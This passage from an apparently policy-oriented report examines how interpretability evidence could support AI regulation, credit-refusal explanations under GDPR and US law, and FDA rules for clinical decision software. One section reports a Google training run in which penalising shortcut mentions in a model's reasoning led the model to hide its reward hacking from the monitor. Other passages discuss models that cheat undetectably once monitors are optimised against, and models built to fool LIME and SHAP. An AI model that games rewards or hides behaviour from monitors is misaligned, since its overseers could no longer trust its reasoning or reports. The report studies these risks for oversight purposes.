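The verifier, or another independent body, sets the minimum scores before the evaluation. The probe must rank a relevant case above an irrelevant one at least 95 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.95). Disabling the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The verifier repeats each analysis in a secure enclave, within a fixed computing budget, and publishes the outcome even if an analysis fails. The developer and verifier can agree on higher minimums but not lower ones.

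Seth and Sankarapu based the probe's minimum score on an experiment with realistic cases of concealment. In that experiment, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Such a score would show that the chatbot's developer has a good lie detector. To show that the chatbot rarely lies, the developer would also have to run the probe on real conversations and report how often it flagged an answer.

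The false alarms would then make the result hard to interpret. A completely honest chatbot would set off this probe on about 1 percent of its answers. A chatbot that deceived users in one answer out of 1,000 would set it off on about 1.1 percent. To tell the two apart, the regulator would need to know the false-alarm rate for that kind of conversation very precisely. If the second chatbot answered ten million questions a day, 10,000 of its answers would be deceptive.

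The pilot also excludes statements that nobody can test on a set of examples, which rules out some of the claims that make Seth and Sankarapu's case for internal evidence strongest. "This model has no hidden objectives" is probably one of these. "The model tells customers about cancellation fees when they ask" would qualify for the pilot, but a regulator could test most of that by posing as a customer. The pilot could still show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if such evidence did no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing well-aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. A regulator should want to see that comparison before it sets a threshold for a probe.

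The models that worry regulators most are also too large for the full procedure. Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers can already run probes and smaller patching experiments in enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models with 405 billion or more is not yet feasible. Neither is a before-and-after comparison, which would require the developer to provide the model as it was before safety training.

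The strongest objection discussed in the proposal is that a circuit or probe can pass every threshold without being what makes the model safe. The proposal therefore requires three kinds of evidence, since faking all three is harder than faking one. But this protection is limited if the methods share a flaw.

Faults in the testing software can also decide whether a model passes. *Auditing the Audit* identifies five kinds of fault that can silently alter or reverse the conclusions of an audit of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In one, a modification meant to make the test harder leaves it unchanged, so a model could appear robust to a modification it never faced. The paper examined its own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models, and none of the ten benchmark-model combinations gave a confirmed result. A rule that requires a certain score therefore also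 needs to require checks on the software that produces it.

### When the measure becomes the target

If a score decides whether a company can sell its model, the company has a reason to train the model to reach that score. Training can raise the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. An accident at Google shows how this can happen.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. The penalty was supposed to discourage shortcuts, but the model could also avoid it by not mentioning them in its reasoning.

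According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

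If the signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions are a fair measure of how many it took, the total rose from 1,000 at the start of training to 1,260 by the end. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. A regulator who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10 percent drop, although the total rose by about a quarter.

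In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other runs.

Google's penalty acted on text, but a developer could also optimise a chatbot against a deception probe. If the developer penalises the chatbot whenever the probe raises an alarm, the chatbot may become more honest, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer detects the deception. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.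 The probe can also become less reliable as a check if the developer never trains on its output but uses it to choose between models. A team that builds twenty versions of the chatbot and releases the one with the fewest alarms may have picked the one on which the probe works worst.

A regulator could keep some of its tests secret and prohibit developers from training on the others. To enforce this ban, it would need records of which measures the developer used in training and in choosing between versions. Google could recognise its problem because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. Similarly, a regulator that relies on a probe also needs a measure of deception that the developer has not used in training.

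### Requiring records

A records rule can work even while the science is immature, because the regulator doesn't have to decide in advance which result is good enough. The chatbot's developer would file what it tested, how, and what it found, including any experiment in which suppressing the model's recognition of a test led to deception. The developer would comply as long as the file was complete and honest, even if the chatbot deceived users, but others could use the file to find the problem. METR, for instance, learned of the gap in Anthropic's scan of its training environments only because Anthropic told it.

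The easiest way to game a records rule is not to run the revealing experiment. Anthropic, for example, could have reported a perfect score on the honeypots if it had not run its suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rule that only requires developers to disclose existing results gives an advantage to those who investigate less. A regulator could reduce this advantage by asking developers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the model behaves differently when its recognition of tests is suppressed. A developer could answer that it had not tested this, but it would have to do so in writing.

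Current laws rely heavily on records. They also set some broad goals, but mostly let developers decide how to show they have met them.

### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the AI Act contains the duty to make high-risk systems transparent to the organisations that deploy them, and Annex IV lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare, including the system's general logic. Neither requires a particular interpretability method or says how faithful an account of the system has to be. (Article 86 deals separately with explanations for people affected by a decision.)

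Article 14, on human oversight, has a similar gap. The people who oversee a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but Seth and Sankarapu note that the article sets no standard of fidelity and names no way to verify it. On a permissive reading, a provider could comply by supplying pictures that highlight the inputs the model weighted most, even though these may reveal little about how the model reached its output.

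Suppose a company sells the chatbot as a tool for screening job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The company could probably describe the system's general logic by explaining its design, training and intended use, without any findings about circuits. If the company did submit a circuit diagram, an inspector would have no test in the Act for whether the diagram was good enough.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. These are technical specifications from the European standards bodies that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. Neither the standards nor the bodies that have to assess some of the systems were ready in time. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this was the stated reason for postponing the high-risk duties. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August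 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the first group of duties will not apply to systems already on the market by December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The amendment also requires the Commission to ask for unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product laws. Companies would then have one set of standards to follow, but the standards bodies have more to settle. Until they finish, a provider can't know whether an account of its system's general logic will need evidence from the system's internals.

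The postponement does not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to the chatbot's developer. For the most advanced of these models, the Code of Practice requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, simulations, red-teaming (testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and model organisms (models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw to study), but not interpretability.

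But the Code also lists a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk. A provider therefore has to consider whether its poor understanding of a model makes the model dangerous, though the list of examples mentions no methods for improving that understanding.

The list does not exclude such methods, and the standard it illustrates can become stricter without an amendment because the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. If internal evidence became the best way to detect deception, the AI Office could argue that providers had to use it. Providers could reply that such evidence is not part of the state of the art as long as auditors reach different conclusions from the same model, and today they would have a good case.

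The Code's requirements for records are more specific. Before release, the provider must send the AI Office a report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test was like, but they are unlikely to include a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

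Other parts of the report could help the Office notice an accident like Google's. The provider must describe the limitations of its safety measures, and the Code gives the example of training on bad behaviour that makes later cases harder to identify. The provider must also report important changes that affect its safety measures, such as a chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. If a penalty on written reasoning affected a released model, the provider would probably have to report this under both requirements, but it could do so only if it had noticed the effect.

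### California, New York and Illinois

California passed SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

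Under this approach, the chatbot's developer could decide that interpretability is essential to its safety work or leave it out, but it would have to explain what safety work it does. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws, because legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Starting with disclosure is sensible for interpretability. If several companies report that white-box methods found faults their other tests had missed, legislators will have a better reason to require such methods than they have now.

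Seth and Sankarapu are more critical of SB 53. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required third-party safety determinations. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the demand for claims about catastrophic risk but dropped many of the mechanisms for checking them. They compared seven sets of AI rules from around the world and judged SB 53 to be the only one under which independent verifiers lacked the necessary access and could not soon get it. They acknowledge that their ratings depend partly on their own view of what verifiers should be able to see. Singer and colleagues are more favourable to the law, but they also say that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI.

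According to Williams and Freund, AI companies' own safety policies served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A leading developer's recommendations for its competitors may therefore indicate what a later law will require.

### Making developers defend their claims

A substantiation rule would work much like the law on advertising. A toothpaste company doesn't have to claim that its product prevents cavities, but if it makes that claim, it needs evidence. The chatbot's developer would likewise need evidence before claiming that the chatbot does not deceive users. Since nobody can currently prove that, the developer would have to make a narrower claim, for example that reviewers found no deception in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations.

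Such a rule does not depend on any particular method and discourages developers from claiming more than their evidence supports. It would have required Anthropic to defend its description of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released.

The rule is also easy to avoid. A developer could say only "We train our models to be honest," which would be true of almost any developer and wouldn't commit it to any result. It could also stop talking about deception, and the public would know less than before. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to make the claim and defend it.

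Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends something close to this for the whole industry. The policy says that if an AI system has wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, its developer should make a strong argument that it will not do so. At first, the argument might be that the system isn't capable enough. As systems improve, the argument would probably have to combine restrictions on what they can do, monitoring, tests of their abilities, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

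The policy mentions mechanistic interpretability only in the column for Anthropic's own plans, and does not recommend that every developer use it to provide this evidence. Once its models can automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic intends to assess their behaviour and tendencies systematically, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". The policy gives a general reason for being less specific about methods in its recommendation to the industry. Earlier versions listed the controls that each level of capability would require, but Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now prefers to say what a developer has to argue.

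This avoids the problem of outdated methods but leaves open what makes an argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Reviewers would then decide case by case what evidence is enough, which requires access and expertise that outside evaluators often lack. Two reviewers might also reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

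A regulator could make these decisions more consistent by requiring the same checks in every argument, whatever tools the developer uses. The developer would show that its method finds nothing in a random network and detects a planted flaw. It would list the reasonable analyses it tried, including those that failed. It would also disclose whether it had used the measure in training or in choosing which version to release. These checks would let a reviewer reject some bad evidence without deciding which interpretability method is best, but they would not prove that the chatbot is honest.

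Reviewers may soon also have to ask whether AI produced the evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that highly capable AI systems might do much of the research behind assessments of their own risks and might be able to manipulate the results, and it recommends very high standards of evidence in that case. If the chatbot's developer used the model to label its own features, write the explanations and summarise the tests, a reviewer would need to repeat at least some of that work without the model's help.

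## The duty to give a person reasons: data protection and credit law

Lawmakers required companies to explain some automated decisions long before anyone studied the inside of a large language model. US lenders have had to give refused applicants their reasons since the 1970s, and EU law on automated decisions dates from 1995. Rules for developers mostly result in documents for a regulator, whereas these older laws require a company to give an explanation to the person affected, such as an applicant refused credit because of a lender's model. The older laws also show how much interpretability could add, because some of the models they cover are simple enough to understand completely, and a lender using one still has to decide what to tell the applicant.

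### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through *Part 1002*, better known as Regulation B, which covers business as well as personal credit. A lender that refuses an application must state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits.

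The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. In May 2022, the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. A law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, explains that this includes lenders whose models are too opaque for them to identify the reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders cannot rely on ticking the reasons printed on its sample form if those do not accurately describe the lender's actual reasons.

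The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, though some writers on interpretability still cite the 2023 circular. The bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both as withdrawn in June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

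The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars only interpreted a rule that still exists. The National Consumer Law Center's online library records the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) as withdrawn, and the center has published a paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn guidance. The bureau also amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal notices. A lender with an opaque model must therefore still give specific reasons, but it no longer has current guidance from the bureau on how to find them.

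### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

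Article 15 lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions of this kind, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for the person. Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only recital 71, in the regulation's introduction, does. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles, but the recitals are not binding. Legislators had removed the right to an explanation from the binding text during negotiations.

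Scholars therefore disagreed for years about whether the right existed. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same "meaningful information" as Article 15, but when they collect or obtain data, which is usually before they have made any decision about the person. Some scholars concluded that a general description of the system is also enough for Article 15. Radtke rejects this reading in *Right to explanation*. A person makes an Article 15 request about their own case, often after a decision, and would gain nothing if the company could send the general notice again.

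Even scholars who accepted the right doubted that it would help many people. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might escape them by having an employee approve each refusal. Credit scores raised a further problem. Lenders often buy them from an agency, so a lender may refuse an applicant without knowing how the agency calculated the score. The agency knows, but it does not make the decision.

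The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract. Applicants can then ask the agency about the logic behind the score, even if a bank employee signed the refusal. The ruling did not determine how much the agency has to tell them, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes.

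### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that answered this question began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that the customer, whom the court calls CK, was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, but lost in October 2019.

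The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it supplied, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city replied that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing more since losing the case.

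CK challenged the city's refusal in court, and an expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what she needed as a minimum:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether EU law required this much disclosure.

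The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile, the Court thought it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

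Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, calls this an unexpected resolution that arguably confirmed the right to an explanation. Radtke also thinks it ends the dispute for now. Other countries' data protection laws do not necessarily go as far. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's law gives people a summary of their data and how it is processed, but no information about a decision.

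The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the agency used other weights to reach the refusal, its statement about equal weighting did not explain the refusal, however easy it was to understand. The CJEU told the agency to explain any difference between the result it had communicated and the one behind the refusal, but set no test for whether an explanation is faithful. The Vienna court had thought CK could verify the explanation only if she received everything on the expert's list, and the CJEU did not adopt that list. A refused applicant may therefore be unable to check whether an explanation is faithful, even if they understand it.

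The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which can check it, weigh the interests on both sides and decide how much the person may see. National law cannot decide this in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

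An expert can compare the explanation of a scorecard's decision with its formula in an afternoon. A neural network's "principles" are harder to establish, since equally competent analysts may describe its mechanism differently. The kind of explanation the Court suggested is easier to check, because the expert can change the applicant's data, run the model again and see whether the decision changes, without knowing how the model works internally.

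### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system what role the system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It could therefore help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading an AI system's ranking.

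BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants these explanations to be detailed enough for people to recognise when a company has violated their rights. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says explanations should cover the system's purpose, the data and other inputs it used, and how it reached the outcome.

Refused borrowers may gain little from Article 86, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that this excludes credit scoring. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already entitles the consumer to a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. National rules under the directive were due to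 apply from 20 November 2026. Radtke thinks the GDPR also leaves little for Article 86 to add beyond an explanation of the AI system's role, such as how several systems interacted. This seems right for fully automated decisions, but the GDPR right is less certain when a person makes the final decision.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that deploys the system has the duty to explain and must base its explanation on the provider's instructions for use. For systems such as credit scoring and hiring tools, the provider's duty to supply those instructions and the rules that classify the systems as high-risk both start only on 2 December 2027.

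A company could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86. A rejected job applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that legislators did not change it when they postponed other provisions. The European Union's 2026 amendment also has an exemption for systems already on the market. This exemption refers to the whole regulation, so those systems may be exempt from Article 86 too.

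### One refusal, several reasons

In an invented example, a lender uses a model that anyone can work out by hand. It calculates a score from an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands of euros:

score = income − 2 × debt − 10

The lender approves everyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 20 scores 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, so the lender refuses the loan and has to name the main reason.

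The lender could compare this applicant with the average applicant, who has an income of 50, debts of 10 and a score of 20. The refused applicant's income is 10 lower, which takes 10 points off the score. Their debt is 10 higher, which takes off 20 points because the formula counts debt twice, so debt is the main reason for the refusal.

The lender could instead compare the refused applicant with one who only just succeeded, with an income of 70, debts of 30 and a score of zero. The refused applicant then loses 30 points for lower income but gains 20 for lower debt. Income is now the main reason for the refusal, and debt counts in the applicant's favour.

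| Compared with | Effect of income | Effect of debt | Total difference | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (50, 10) | −10 | −20 | −30 | Debt |
| A borderline applicant (70, 30) | −30 | +20 | −10 | Income |

Both calculations are correct. SHAP would give the same figures if the lender compared the applicant with groups that had these averages, because for a formula like this it multiplies each input's distance from the group average by its weight. LIME would ideally recover the weights, 1 for income and −2 for debt. The weights show the effect of an extra thousand of income or debt, but not how far this applicant's income or debt is from anyone else's.

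In the US, the official interpretation of Regulation B lets lenders choose the reasons they give a refused applicant by comparing that person with all applicants, or with those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same person different reasons, and both would comply.

This model is fully visible, so opacity does not cause the disagreement. Interpretability research might show that a neural network calculates something like this formula, but the lender would still have to choose a comparison. The right choice depends on what the applicant wants to know. The first comparison explains why they did worse than most people, and the second explains what separates them from those who narrowly succeeded.

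A counterfactual explanation states what change would have reversed the decision, so it does not require choosing a comparison group. This applicant would have got the loan if their income had been 10 higher or their debt 5 lower. This is the kind of explanation the CJEU had in mind for credit profiles. The applicant can understand it without knowing the formula, and a court can verify it by running the model on the changed data.

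But the lender still has to choose which changes to mention. An income 4 higher and debts 3 lower would also have been enough. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the possible combinations of changes are practically endless, and many are useless to the applicant. Górski gives the example of telling a 55-year-old that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. Some methods therefore suggest only changes people can make, such as cancelling a credit card.

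Leaving out characteristics that people cannot change makes the advice more useful but may hide the best ground for a complaint, since these include many that anti-discrimination law protects. A 55-year-old might cancel a card as advised and never learn that their age had counted against them. An explanation should therefore leave out different things for someone who wants a loan next year than for someone who suspects discrimination.

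### When the lender picks the explanation

A lender could exploit this freedom. Suppose the lender in the example deducts the final 10 points only from people who live in certain neighbourhoods, including the applicant's. The applicant would have scored zero and got the loan if they had lived elsewhere.

The lender can still truthfully say that an income 10 higher would have been enough. It can also compare the applicant only with people from the same neighbourhood. Everyone in that group has lost the same 10 points, so the address explains none of the difference between their scores and drops off the list of reasons. Researchers call the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair "fairwashing", and here the lender can do it without making a false statement.

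A dishonest lender could go further and build a model that misleads LIME and SHAP, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. These methods feed a model altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real case. The researchers' model discriminated in real cases but applied a harmless rule when it detected such copies, so the explanations described the harmless rule.

Volkswagen's emissions software worked in a similar way, and an auditor can likewise expose this kind of model by testing it under realistic conditions. The auditor could, for example, compare real decisions about people with similar finances in different neighbourhoods. This method requires access to many applications, which a refused applicant does not have. It also would not stop a lender from choosing a flattering comparison group for a model that behaves the same in tests and in use.

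Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the company explaining a decision and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests. The company can choose the method, its settings and the comparison group, and the person cannot tell whether a different choice would reveal more. This is a strong objection to letting lenders rely on attribution scores. It applies less to counterfactuals, because someone else can check them, although the lender can still leave out any that would reflect badly on it.

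A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing the form of the explanation. For example, it could require the lender to list the smallest change in each input that would have reversed the decision, including inputs the applicant cannot change. In the altered example, the list would be an income higher by 10, a debt lower by 5, or a different neighbourhood. The applicant would see that a different neighbourhood would have reversed the decision, and a court could check all three items by querying the model.

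Such a list could still miss indirect discrimination. A larger model might infer an applicant's neighbourhood from the shops where they use their card, so no single input would show that the neighbourhood mattered. An auditor with access to the model's internals could look for such an inference, then alter it and see whether the decisions change. This is a promising use for interpretability in credit, but a fair-lending investigator might find the same discrimination more easily by comparing refusal rates across neighbourhoods.

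### Using a reason to contest a decision

People can contest a decision more easily if they know what to dispute. The applicant in the example might discover that the lender had recorded debts of 20 instead of 14. With the correct figure, their score would be 40 − 28 − 10 = 2, and the lender would have to approve the loan under its own rule. They are more likely to find the error if the lender names debt as the reason. US rules would permit a notice that named only income, but that would give the applicant no cause to check the debt figure.

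An applicant can receive an accurate reason for a refusal and still not know whether the lender was entitled to use it. Górski argues that a company should not only tell someone that their age contributed 40 percent to a refusal but also have to justify the decision in law, an approach Górski calls "justifiable AI". The distinction between explaining and justifying comes from the philosophy of science, which separates how a scientist arrived at an idea from the evidence that supports it. The Consumer Credit Directive provides a standard for this justification by allowing lenders to use only relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate for assessing the loan.

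A justification cannot replace a faithful explanation, because a lender could write a lawful argument for a decision that actually depended on other factors in its model. In the altered example, the lender could cite the applicant's debts and leave out the neighbourhood. An applicant needs to know what information the model used before they can ask whether the lender was allowed to use it.

How much a reason helps an applicant also depends on the legal grounds for a challenge. Before July 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for using a neutral factor that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Cooley reports that the new rule removes this test. The lender's duty to give reasons has not changed, but an American applicant who learns that a lender penalises their neighbourhood can no longer use the test to challenge the practice and would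 need other grounds, such as intentional discrimination.

There is some evidence that these laws influence companies. Górski cites surveys in which financial institutions gave explainable AI a high priority, and names legal requirements as one of the main reasons organisations adopt internal rules on it. But an institution that prioritises explainability can still send applicants misleading explanations.

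Court cases provide better evidence about individual explanations, and *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) uses GDPR case law to suggest how courts should interpret Article 86 of the AI Act. But court cases cannot show how often companies comply, because they leave out people who received a good explanation, never asked for one or gave up. CK's persistence was probably unusual. More than five years after the agency lost in court, judges were still deciding what it had to tell her about a €10 phone contract.

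The laws are less useful for finding out whether a model treats different groups fairly. A lender could give every applicant an accurate reason while its model refused one group far more often than another with similar finances. No single explanation would reveal this, because the difference appears only across many decisions. The scores that the expert in CK's case asked for might have shown part of it, but an applicant has no general right to see how a lender treated other applicants.

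## Explanations for professionals: medicine and banking supervision

A refused borrower usually has to take the lender's explanation on trust. A doctor can compare software's advice with the patient's symptoms and the medical literature, and decide not to follow it. US law has relied on this difference since 2016, when Congress exempted some medical software from regulation on condition that a professional can check the basis of its advice. Bank supervisors rely on validators, experts whose job is to find faults in a bank's models.

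### Software that a doctor can check

Software that helps diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device in the US, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made an exception for some software that supports clinical decisions. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued in January. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four conditions:

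1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information of the kind doctors exchange with each other or with patients, such as a blood pressure reading or a radiologist's written report.
3. It supports the judgement of a health professional without replacing it. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

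The first condition rules out much medical AI. Software that reads chest X-rays is a device, however well its output is explained. The fourth condition, independent review, also rules out urgent uses. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from their weight, smoking history and a few test results, provided it meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the prediction.

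The FDA previously discussed this time limit under the third condition. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that moving it changes little in practice and that developers still don't know which decisions count as time-critical.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. Doctors should be able to judge whether the data represent their patients. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and warn of missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. They are not binding, and developers can meet the condition in another way.

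### When the reason shown is not the real one

Suppose a hospital uses software that estimates the risk that a patient's infection will resist ordinary antibiotics. For one patient, it reports a 40 percent risk and gives a recent hospital stay as the main reason. The doctor finds this plausible, because people pick up resistant bacteria in hospitals. But the estimate actually depends almost entirely on the patient's age, which the software also lists among its inputs. Has the doctor reviewed the basis for the recommendation?

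Doctors have seen the basis for the software's advice if "basis" means medical grounds that would justify it. This reading works well when a published guideline connects the reason to the recommendation. If a guideline says that patients with a recent hospital stay should receive a particular drug, the doctor can check the guideline and whether the patient had a recent stay, and it doesn't matter how the software reached its answer. But nobody can work out from a hospital stay whether a risk is 20 or 40 percent, so the doctor has to use the stated reason to decide how far to trust the number.

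An unfaithful reason can then lead the doctor to make a mistake. If they know that the record of the hospital stay is wrong, they will discount an estimate that hardly depended on it. If the recorded age is wrong, they will see no reason to doubt the estimate, even though it depended on age.

The FDA's comments favour a stricter reading, in which the basis for a recommendation is whatever produced it. According to a transcript of the guidance by the consultancy Innolitics, the agency says that understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient" helps doctors. The FDA also recommends that software identify the inputs it used. The software in the example discloses all its inputs but misreports which one mattered, and none of the recommendations includes a test for that. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests, but these would show only whether doctors understand the display.

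This gap matters more for exempt software because the FDA does not review it before sale, so the doctor is the main safeguard. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to discover that the reasons are unfaithful. The FDA could recommend that developers check for this by removing the hospital stay from many patients' records and seeing whether the estimates change.

If the software is a device, its developer must give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective, but no general rule requires a faithful reason for each output. A device can therefore be opaque if it performs well enough. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. They want users to know a device's purpose, performance and limitations and, when available, its logic. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that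 labels explain how a device uses AI and how well it performs, and suggested including a short summary called a model card. Exempt software avoids FDA review partly because it gives reasons for its outputs, though nobody has to check those reasons.

### What clinicians did with biased advice

The independent-review condition rests on the assumption that professionals who can see the basis for advice will notice when it is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in a randomised study published in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of up to nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, reviewed their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

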